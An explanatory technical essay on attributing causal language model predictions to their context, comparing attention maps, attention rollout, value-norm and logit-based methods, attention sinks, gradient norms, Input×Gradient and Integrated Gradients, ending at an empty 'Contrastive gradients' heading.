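# Attention Maps, Gradient Attribution and Context Perturbation as Explanations of Causal Language Models

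## Causal language models and what there is to explain

A causal language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, which build an answer by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. The context is all the text available to the model for a given prediction. Researchers and users often want to know which parts of the context mattered, and three families of methods are used to estimate this. The first uses the attention weights inside the model, the second takes gradients of its output, and the third removes or shortens the context and compares the results. Each yields an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of the context mattered.

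Take this context:

> The bridge opened in 1932. It is painted grey. When did the bridge open?

Suppose the model's next prediction is "1932". That prediction is the target, the output to explain. The sources are the parts of the context that receive scores. They can be single words or whole sentences. If they are sentences, the example has three sources.

### From text to a prediction

The model works on tokens, which are often smaller than words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the usual vocabulary, which holds common words, frequent word segments such as "ing" and "pre", and single characters, so it can express any text. Splitting text into letters alone would make very long sequences, and a vocabulary of whole words would be huge and still fail on new words. Real vocabularies often split a year into two or more tokens, but the example treats "1932"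 as one.

The model has learned an embedding for every token in its vocabulary, which is a list of numbers, or vector. It combines each input token's embedding with information about the token's position and passes the result through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the vector at each position as a running total to which every layer adds. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward block then processes each position separately.

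At the end, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, logits of 2 and 0 would give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 102 and 100 would give the same probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others.

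Papers often report the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability, which is 0 for a certain token and falls without limit as the token becomes less likely. It has the convenience of adding up. The probability of a sequence is a product,

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

so its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

In that product, each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it. A causal mask enforces this by preventing each position from attending to later ones. ("Causal" refers to the order of the text, not to cause and effect.) In the example, the vector at "1932" in the first sentence cannot contain information about the question, because the question comes later. Any link between the date and the question has to form at the later positions, which can attend to earlier ones.

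### Attention heads and gradients

Looking back is the job of attention heads, and each layer has several. When the model predicts "1932", a head at the last position goes through these steps:

1. It multiplies the current position's vector by a learned matrix to get a query, q.
2. It multiplies the vector at each position j by two other learned matrices to get a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The mask sets the result for any later position to minus infinity.
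4. It applies softmax to these results. That gives the attention weights, αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d), which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Results of 2, 1 and 0 would become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly 0.
5. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights, Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ. A further matrix maps the sum back to full size, and the layer adds it to the current position's vector.

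The smallest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it computes 144 sets of attention weights for the last position alone.

A gradient describes a slope. If a score equals x², then at x = 3 its slope is 6, and moving x by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.06. For a language model, the score might be the logit of "1932", and the inputs are the numbers in the embeddings. The gradient lists the slope for each of those numbers, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. Ferrando and colleagues interpret the gradient as the model's sensitivity to each element of the input.

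### Three questions in one

Someone who sees the answer may ask, "Why did the model say 1932?" That can mean at least three things:

- Where did the model read from, that is, from which earlier positions did its attention heads take information?
- What is the output sensitive to, that is, which token's embedding would change the score of "1932" fastest if it moved slightly?
- What would change if text were missing, that is, how much less likely would "1932" be without the first sentence, or without the second?

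Attention weights give evidence about which tokens the model draws information from, gradients about how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input, and context perturbation about what happens when text is removed. These methods can disagree. If the score is x², its slope at x = 3 is 6, so extrapolating from the slope predicts that lowering x to 0 would reduce the score by 18, but the actual fall is 9. Attention and perturbation can also disagree. Suppose the first sentence of a prompt correctly says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, and a later question asks when it opened. The attention heads might well take the date from the context, yet deleting the first sentence might change the output little, because the model could have learned the year in training.

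In *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, Cífka and Liutkus (2022) follow a prediction as the visible context grows backwards one token at a time. They held that this method answers different questions from attention and saliency maps (displays of gradient scores) and is therefore "complementary rather than a substitute". A high score means that a token adds something the text after it does not already supply, not that the token matters in isolation.

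This argument rests on definitions, and two different questions can still have the same answer in practice. If gradients ranked the sources just as removal does, a researcher could use gradients instead of removal, which needs many more runs of the model. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, take roughly this view, treating erasure of a token as a direct measurement of its effect and the gradient as an approximation that takes less computation. Researchers have to test experimentally how good the approximation is.

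### Choosing the target

"Why 1932?" is also vague about what needs explaining. The model outputs a number for every token in its vocabulary, and whoever computes an attribution must choose one of these numbers, or a combination of them, to explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists five things an attribution should state: the score it explains, what it holds fixed, the output, the process that generates the output, and the parts of the text that may receive credit.

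The simplest choice is the logit of the one token. However, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that a change in one logit may be mostly a shift that all the logits share, which softmax cancels, and that the logit can even move in the opposite direction to the token's probability. The log-probability and the probability avoid both problems.

The choice of target affects the results. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, to explain the logit, log-probability and probability of the same output tokens on 120 questions with the model OLMoE-1B-7B. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical order. The lowest correlation was between log-probability and probability, even though one rises whenever the other does. At any single point, their gradients differ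 by a factor that is the same for every input token, so a plain gradient would rank the tokens identically. Along a path that factor varies, so the order can change. The 0.47 therefore reflects the use of Integrated Gradients as well as the choice of target.

A second option is to explain why the model predicts one token rather than another. Yin and Neubig use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution tends to give the most credit to the preceding word, "from", which accounts for little beyond the "-ing" form. A contrastive attribution highlights "dog" when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" when it is compared with "walking". Explaining a single token without a contrast mixes evidence about grammar, tense and topic. In the bridge example, the date in the first sentence probably decides between "1932" and "1933", whereas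 "When" may do more to decide between "1932" and "grey".

The target can also be the whole distribution over next tokens. Cífka and Liutkus preferred this because a text often has many plausible continuations, and the probability of the actual one does not reflect the others. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) built a gradient score for each of three targets: the logit of one token, the full distribution, and the model's confidence. Their examples of translating Dante show when the choice of target matters. For "mondo", the model strongly favoured "world", so a single-token target would be enough. For a harder phrase about being brought to another person's mind, the probability was spread over several phrasings, and choosing one to explain would have been arbitrary. A bare date is more like "mondo" than like the harder phrase, so a single-token target suits it better.

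Finally, the target can be a full sentence or more. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of an entire response, or of a statement selected from it given the response so far. When an answer is longer than one token, the model's own earlier words become part of its context and can receive credit. If the model replies "The bridge opened in 1932", for example, "The bridge opened in" can receive credit for the year. In Nguyen's test, the model's earlier output received 29% of the attribution and the user's question 25%, with much of the remainder going to formatting tokens. Someone who wanted to know which part of the prompt mattered could wrongly conclude that the prompt hardly did. Restricting the credit to the prompt also changed about half of the top five prompt tokens. These figures come from short answers and one gradient method, so the exact shares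 may not carry over to other settings.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards for judging an attribution. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A heat map that highlights "1932" in the first sentence would seem plausible to almost anyone, whether or not the model had used that token.

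For this reason they argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, even to measure whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, although every map was false. In practice, people have often found a language model's explanations of itself persuasive even when its prediction was wrong, according to recent studies cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026).

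Faithfulness is much harder to measure, since nobody has a direct record of the model's reasoning to compare explanations with. Researchers use proxies instead, but these rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail in some cases. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs.

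### Causing a statement and supporting it

A source can support a statement without having caused it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls an attribution corroborative if it finds sources that support the output, and contributive if it finds sources that led the model to produce it. Its contributive definition covers only training data, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the context. If the model misread the first sentence and answered "1923", a corroborative method would find nothing, since no sentence supports that date, but a contributive method should still find the first sentence. Attention maps, gradients and context perturbation are all meant to give contributive attributions.

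The citations that many systems attach to their answers can be correct without being faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that could already name Berlin as the capital of Germany without any document, and then cites one that agrees. The document supports the answer but did not produce it. To look for such behaviour, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues copied a few words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. They judged up to 57% of citations unfaithful.

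Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and got lower rates of 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on web pages. They scored every answer, whereas the original test counted only those in which the planted words reappeared, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. This is good evidence that citations can follow matching words, but it does not show which passage, if any, produced the answer. Testing that would require changing the Ledger article and seeing whether the answer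 changed.

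## How attention maps are built and what they answer

An attention map addresses the first of the three questions about the bridge: which positions did the model's heads take information from when it predicted "1932", and in what proportion? The model computes the attention weights itself, so nobody has to estimate them. But there are thousands of weights for every token, and each describes one step inside one layer, so researchers have tried several ways of combining them into a single score per token.

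### Raw and averaged weights

For one head, the map is a square table A, whose entry Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j. The causal mask sets every entry to the right of the diagonal to zero. An explanation of the next token uses the last row.

A raw attention weight gives the exact share of position j in the mixture that one head passes on, and nothing more. In the first layer, the vector at position j holds little besides information about its own token, but in later layers it also contains information from earlier positions. By the sixth layer, for example, the vector at the full stop after "1932" may contain the date. A head could then get the year by attending to the full stop, where a reader of the map sees only punctuation.

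In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. To estimate each word's importance, they replaced it with an "unknown" token and measured how much the output changed. The average rank correlation between the raw attention weights and these importance estimates was 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last.

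The simplest way to get one map from many is to average over all L layers and H heads:

Ā = (1/LH) Σₗ Σₕ A⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾.

Averaging over heads and layers turns the smallest GPT-2's 144 tables into one, whose rows still sum to 1. The reader no longer has to choose a head, but every head counts equally. Suppose one of the 12 heads in a layer gives "1932" a weight of 0.9 and the other eleven give it 0.01 each. The average is 0.084, which would hardly show on a heat map. Averaging over layers also treats a weight in the twelfth layer as if it pointed at the original token, so the problem of the full stop remains.

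### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout to trace information back through the layers to the original tokens. Because layers add to a position's vector and do not replace it, the position keeps what it had. Rollout represents this by mixing each layer's attention table, averaged over heads, with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

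Âₗ = 0.5Aₗ + 0.5I.

It then multiplies the layers together:

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁.

The multiplication sums the contributions of all the paths by which information from a token could have reached a position. If the last position takes a share of 0.3 from the full stop in the second layer, and the full stop took a share of 0.4 from "1932" in the first, that path adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the credit for "1932". Averaging the raw weights leaves out these indirect paths.

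On the verb task, rollout's last-layer correlation with the replacement test was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for raw weights. The gain was smaller when Abnar and Zuidema compared the maps with gradients (0.54 against 0.46), and it almost disappeared on a sentiment classifier (0.13 against 0.09). They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from each token. It did as well as rollout or slightly better, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length. *AtMan* (2023), which introduces its own method based on suppressing attention, rules out attention flow for large language models because it needs too much computation.

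Rollout is still a simplification because it leaves out the value vectors and the feedforward blocks, and its half-and-half mixture is a convention rather than a measured value. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets rollout as a description of how information could spread through attention, not as an exact account of how the model's vectors change.

### Rollout under a causal mask

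Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask. They warned that both of their methods would be biased toward the first tokens in a causal model, and that users should first correct for how many positions each token can attend to. The bias can be large even with two tokens.

The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0). Let the second split its attention equally, with the row (0.5, 0.5). After mixing with the identity, the second row becomes (0.25, 0.75), so the second token keeps 0.75 of its own share in each layer. If every layer is the same, the shares at the second position develop like this:

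| Layers | Share of the first token | Share of the second token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 32 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The first token can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. After 32 layers it has nearly all the credit, even though it received no more than half of the attention in any layer. The calculation doesn't take into account what the words are.

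*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for stacked attention layers without the residual path, which lets each position keep its old vector. As depth grows, the first token's share approaches 1 exponentially fast, regardless of the text. Limiting each token to a window of recent positions slows this convergence but does not stop it.

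Credit still collapses onto the first token if the residual path has a fixed strength. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed weight of one half with a weight λₗ for each layer, so that Âₗ = (1 − λₗ)I + λₗAₗ. They proved that, as the number of layers grows without limit, credit collapses onto the first token unless the λₗ have a finite sum. The sum is infinite when every λₗ is one half.

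They also measured λ in real models by comparing the size of the vectors before and after each attention block:

λ = (‖new vector‖ + ‖attention output‖ − ‖old vector‖) / (2‖new vector‖).

If the old vector has length 10 and attention adds 1 in the same direction, λ is (11 + 1 − 10)/22, or about 0.09. If λ had that value in every layer, the second token in the example would keep about 0.23 of its share after 32 layers, instead of 0.0001.

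Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared three kinds of rollout with the average influence of each position, as measured by gradients. They calculated how far credit would have to move, on average, to make the two profiles match, as a fraction of the text's length. Across ten models and three collections of text, this distance was 0.62 for rollout without a residual path. The fixed half removed almost none of the bias, leaving a distance of 0.60, while the measured λ removed most of it, reducing the distance to 0.09.

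This is strong evidence about positions but weaker evidence about explanations, because the profiles are averages over many texts, and for half of the models Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the influence of the words from the attention tables. A map can match the average profile perfectly without showing that "1932" mattered more than "grey" in a particular prompt.

On individual prompts, standard rollout has done badly. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 3.1-8B 350 questions whose answers appeared in an accompanying passage, and measured how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens. Rollout scored 0.147, compared with 0.113 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. In a similar test, *AtMan* reports an average precision of 23.1 for rollout and 73.7 for its own method. When the input included images, rollout gave most of the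 credit to the last two image patches, possibly also because of the mask. Discarding the first token's score would therefore not have fixed those maps.

### Taking account of the value vectors

A head's output is a sum of vectors, and the weight is only one of two things that determine how much each position adds. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output as Σⱼ αⱼf(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) is the vector at position j after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. They proposed to score each position by the length of what it adds:

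score(j) = ‖αⱼf(xⱼ)‖.

If one position has a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.08. Another position with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, five times as long. A map of raw weights would rank the first position higher.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that this happens systematically in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. The marker that separates two passages received very large weights, but its transformed vectors were short, so it added little. Across heads and texts, the weight on this marker and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT's vectors were also shorter for common words than for rare ones, while its weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

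In translation, the scores can be compared with word pairs that people have matched by hand. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on a German–English model, the error rate against these pairs was 48.6% with raw weights and 41.4% with vector lengths. Agreement with human word pairs tests plausibility more than faithfulness, but the lower error rate suggests that the lengths contain information the weights lack.

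Value-norm weighting corrects the attention map of one head in one layer, but it does not trace contributions back to the original tokens. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) describes two later methods. GlobEnc combines vector lengths with rollout, and DecompX also carries each token's contribution through the feedforward blocks. However, a vector's length leaves out its direction, so two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a long vector can be irrelevant to the token the model predicts.

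### Following contributions to the target's logit

All the maps described so far are limited because they do not depend on the target. The weights at the last position are the same whether someone asks about "1932", "1933" or "grey". Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues introduced ALTI-Logit, which connects the attention heads to a chosen logit.

Because the final vector is a running total of what the layers added, the logit of a token w is a sum too. With U_w as w's column in the output matrix, and leaving out constant terms, it is

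logit(w) = x⁰·U_w + Σₗ oˡ·U_w + Σₗ Σⱼ cˡⱼ·U_w,

where x⁰ is the last token's embedding, oˡ is what the feedforward block in layer l adds, and cˡⱼ is what the attention heads in that layer bring from position j. The method then works as follows:

1. For each layer and position, it computes cˡⱼ·U_w, the number of logits that the position adds to w or takes away from it.
2. It estimates which input tokens make up the vector at each position, using a product of layer tables as in rollout. The shares in these tables come from the transformed vectors instead of the raw weights.
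3. It divides each position's logits among the input tokens according to those shares, and adds up the results over all layers.

In one of the paper's examples, two positions add 10 and 4 logits to the word "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. Unlike an attention weight or a vector's length, this score can be negative. Subtracting the scores for "1933" from those for "1932" can also explain why the model predicts "1932" rather than "1933".

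Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on sentences in which grammar determines the next word. In "A report about the Impressionists has", the singular "report" requires "has" rather than "have", and ALTI-Logit attributed the prediction to "report". They measured how high each method ranked such words, with 1 meaning always first. On one set of sentences with a misleading noun between subject and verb, GPT-2 Small's maps scored 0.95 with ALTI-Logit, 0.62 with a plain gradient score and 0.56 with removal of single tokens. But on sentences where the presence of "even" decides whether "also" or "ever" can follow, ALTI-Logit scored 0.42, below both random scores (0.60) and the gradient score (0.79). The tests also assume that the model uses the same words a grammarian would.

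Two approximations limit the method. It does not divide the feedforward term among the input tokens, although Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues themselves found that single units in the feedforward blocks promote singular nouns after "this" and plural ones after "these". It also computes its shares by multiplying layer tables, so the shares may drift toward the first token in deep models, though this drift should be milder with measured shares than with the fixed half. Its developers recommend using it for debugging and together with other methods.

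### Attention sinks

Models put most of their attention on positions that provide little information, and even a perfect way of combining the weights has to deal with this. An attention sink is a position that draws a large share of attention while contributing little content, so high attention alone does not make a sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of the heads.

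A common explanation is that, because the weights in each row must sum to 1, a head that attends to dates still has to distribute all its attention when the text contains no date. If the first token's value vector is short, the head can put the weight there and add almost nothing, much as BERT's heads do with the separator. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this sink is useful to the model because it lets a head avoid mixing the vectors of different positions. Too much mixing over many layers would make those vectors hard to tell apart.

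A heat map of attention weights doesn't show the lengths of the transformed vectors that the weights multiply. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to the opening "The" of the bridge example, 0.06 to "1932" and 0.04 to everything else. On the map, the model appears to have answered mainly because of "The". But if the transformed vectors for "The" and "1932" have lengths of 0.1 and 3, their contributions are 0.09 and 0.18, so the date contributes twice as much.

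Value norms are a better correction than deleting the first column and rescaling the rest to sum to 1, because they leave an idle head looking idle. Deleting and rescaling would raise the weight of "1932" from 0.06 to 0.60, which makes the map easier to read but makes a nearly idle head look like one that concentrates on the date. It would also miss other sinks, since Su and colleagues list delimiters and other tokens with little meaning among the places where causal models develop them.

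Methods that save memory by discarding parts of a long context often keep the sink tokens deliberately, because the heads rely on them to absorb attention. The first token can therefore be necessary for the model to work normally without helping to explain why the answer was "1932" and not "1933".

Sinks and the bias of rollout both favour the first token. The model learns sinks in training, and they are visible in a single head. The bias of rollout comes from multiplying tables under a causal mask, so it appears even if no head has a sink. A sink makes this bias stronger. If the second token in the earlier example gave 0.9 of its attention to the first, it would keep 0.55 of its share per layer and less than 0.001 after 12 layers.

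Newer designs can reduce sinks. Su and colleagues describe gated attention, in which the model learns an input-dependent gate that can weaken a head's output. This makes sinks less necessary, but anyone reading the model's attention maps has to account for the gate, because a head's weights can look sharply focused while the gate blocks almost all of its output.

### Why heads differ, and the case of retrieval heads

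Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, so heads in the same layer can attend to different tokens and pass on different information. Induction heads, for example, copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If the model has written "The bridge opened in", an induction head at "in" can attend to "1932", the token that followed "in" in the first sentence.

Retrieval heads fetch a piece of the context that the model then uses in its answer. Their weights are much more informative about where the date came from than those of a head that tracks punctuation or attends mostly to a sink. If there are only a few retrieval heads, they are also the heads whose weights an average is most likely to hide.

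Predicting names is a well-studied example of such fetching. In a test sentence from Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, Yvette and Angie are working together, and "Yvette decided to give a banana to" should be followed by "Angie". In GPT-2 Small, three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers read from the earlier "Angie" and raise the logit of that name, while two others, in the eleventh and twelfth layers, read from the same token and lower it. So even for a correctly chosen head, the attention weights alone don't show whether the token it reads from helped or hindered the prediction.

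Lan and colleagues based their method on the idea that the strongest head matters most. For each input token, they take the highest weight that any head in a layer gives it, blend it with a small constant so that one weak layer cannot erase the token's score, and multiply the results across layers. On the same 350 questions where rollout scored 0.147, their method scored 0.601. Using the average over heads instead of the highest weight lowered the score only to 0.570, so most of the advantage over rollout must come from something else, probably using the generating position's direct weights instead of multiplying through every indirect path.

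Lan and colleagues' method also pointed to the answer most clearly before the model began to write it, in about 98% of cases. A map computed only for the answer's tokens could therefore miss the step at which the model retrieved the answer. But they scored each method at whichever step gave the best result for that question, and a user who doesn't already know the answer couldn't identify that step.

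Taking the maximum is a rule of thumb. A more systematic method, AT2, learns from experiments how much each head should count. In other experiments, researchers have changed the attention weights and observed the output to try to settle the long debate over whether attention is an explanation.

### When there is no map to read

Attention weights are available only to someone who can run the model and inspect its internals. Online model services typically return text and perhaps some token probabilities, so their customers cannot build these maps.

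The difficulty with open models is that fast attention code such as FlashAttention never stores the whole table. It processes the table in small blocks to save time and memory, so one has to switch to slower code or recompute the weights to get them. For a text of 4,000 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the full tables have about 16 billion entries and take up roughly 33 gigabytes at two bytes each. The rows for a single position need only about 8 megabytes.

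Lan and colleagues measured the same contrast. On summaries of news articles up to 3,936 tokens long, Llama 3.1-8B's peak memory use was 16,088 megabytes without any explanation method, 17,998 with their method, which uses only the rows of the generated tokens, and 42,649 with rollout. Rollout also cut the speed from 7.5 to 3.0 tokens per second. These averages understate rollout's memory use and overstate its speed because they exclude some of the longer texts, on which it ran out of memory.

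Some language models do not use attention and therefore have no attention maps. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, name state-space models and linear recurrent networks as alternatives that are gaining ground. These models carry a running summary of the text from token to token instead of computing weights over earlier positions. A model that combines both designs has maps only for its attention layers, and these maps omit any information that passed through the other layers.

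## How gradient attribution works and what it answers

Unlike most attention maps, gradients depend on the target and take account of the feedforward blocks. They measure how much the score of "1932" would change if one token's embedding changed slightly. The backward pass starts from that score and works back through the layers, multiplying the slopes of successive steps and adding up the results over all routes. A token's gradient therefore covers its influence through every head's queries, keys and values, and through the feedforward blocks.

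A gradient describes how the model responds to very small changes in the embeddings of the actual input. These changes don't correspond to any edit of the text, because tokens have separate embeddings and a point very close to the embedding of "1932" belongs to no token. Predicting what would happen if someone replaced or deleted a word therefore requires further assumptions.

### Gradient norm and Input×Gradient

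An embedding has hundreds or thousands of entries, each with its own slope, but an attribution needs a single score per token. Write S for the target's score, xᵢ for the embedding of token i and gᵢ for the gradient of S with respect to xᵢ. The gradient norm is the size of that vector:

GradientNorm(i) = ‖gᵢ‖.

Yin and Neubig measure the gradient's size by summing the absolute values of its entries, while Liu and colleagues use its Euclidean length, ‖gᵢ‖. If the embedding moves a small distance ε in any direction, the score changes by at most about ε‖gᵢ‖. Neither measure can be negative, so neither shows whether a token raises or lowers the target's score.

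Input×Gradient keeps the sign by taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

Input×Gradient(i) = gᵢ · xᵢ.

Gradient-times-input estimates how far the score would fall if a token's embedding shrank to zero. It assumes the slope stays constant as the embedding shrinks, so the estimate is exact if the model is linear.

For an embedding of (2, 1) with a gradient of (0.3, −0.4), the gradient norm is 0.7 as a sum of absolute values and 0.5 as a Euclidean length. Input×Gradient is the dot product, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Some papers use the same name for a different calculation. In their comparisons, Liu and colleagues multiply the two vectors entry by entry and take the Euclidean length of the result, which is 0.72 here and can never be negative. Two papers that report "Input×Gradient" can therefore rank the same tokens differently.

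### Saturation

Gradient attribution can assign a score of zero to an input that the output depends on. For example, the function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 its value is 1 and its slope is 0, so both the gradient norm and Input×Gradient are 0, even though lowering x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used this function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue that plain gradients fail a basic requirement. If an input differs from a baseline in one feature and the two produce different outputs, that feature should receive a non-zero score. The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of information.

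Language models also saturate in the final softmax over the vocabulary. If the target token has probability p, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, and the slope of its probability is p(1 − p). If a model gives "1932" a probability of 0.999, both slopes are about 0.001, so the gradients of the probability and log-probability will be tiny. The gradient of the logit itself has no such factor. The softmax's shrinkage affects all the tokens in the context together, so it mainly distorts comparisons between different predictions. Saturation deeper in the network can affect some tokens and not others, which can change how their attributions rank.

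### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Here gᵢ(·) is the gradient for token i at a point on the line, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For min(x, 1) with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the point at t is 2t. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½, and Integrated Gradients gives 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full difference. For the earlier example of x² at x = 3, the average slope on the way from 0 is 3, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9, which matches the actual fall, instead of 18.

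These results follow from a property called completeness. The scores of all the tokens add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ IG(i) = F(x) − F(x′),

where F is the score being explained. In practice a program replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 gradient computations. Completeness offers a convenient check, since a sum that misses the true difference means that there are too few points.

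Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose the output is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. A method that switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders gives each a score of ½. Leave-one-out gives each a score of 1, because the output falls to 0 if either input is set to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the first two results and concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". The same difficulty arises when a model's answer requires two facts from the context.

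Sundararajan et al. (2017) used axioms to defend integrating gradients along a straight line. They argued that among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only this one always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four other sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods.

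None of this guarantees that the scores predict how the model behaves when the text changes. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that are both complete and linear, where linear means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. Such methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to nearby changes in its input. The theorem does not establish how often this happens in language models, so experiments are needed to find out.

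### Why text has no obvious baseline

For an image, a black picture is a reasonable baseline to represent "nothing there". For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested replacing each embedding with a vector of zeros, but no token has that embedding and the model never saw it in training. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. The points between the baseline and the input are also a problem, because a blend of 40% "bridge" and 60% zero doesn't correspond to any word. Some newer variants follow a bent path that stays closer to real embeddings.

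Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along the line from the baseline to the real input in LLaMA-3.2 1B. For the prediction "liberal" in their prompt, the plain gradient norm highlights the word "Columbia", while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives most of the credit to early tokens. About 1% of the way to the real input, the gradients were concentrated on the first positions and fell off roughly exponentially after them. These gradients were also large enough to dominate the average. Further along the line, function words such as "and" often scored highest. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern near the baseline to attention sinks. They examined only one prompt this closely, and Integrated Gradients did come out ahead in one of their twelve later comparisons. Still, the example shows that a method meant to fix the plain gradient's problems can be influenced by how the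 model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

One solution is to use a reference closer to real text. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) uses the embedding of a whitespace token. Arora and colleagues compare the input with a second, deliberately different text. In the bridge example, that text might say that the bridge opened in 1945. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then zero for every token the two texts share, so only the year can receive a nonzero attribution at the level of the embeddings. This answers a much clearer question, what "1932" contributed compared with "1945", but gives no information about the words that stayed the same.

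### Contrastive gradients

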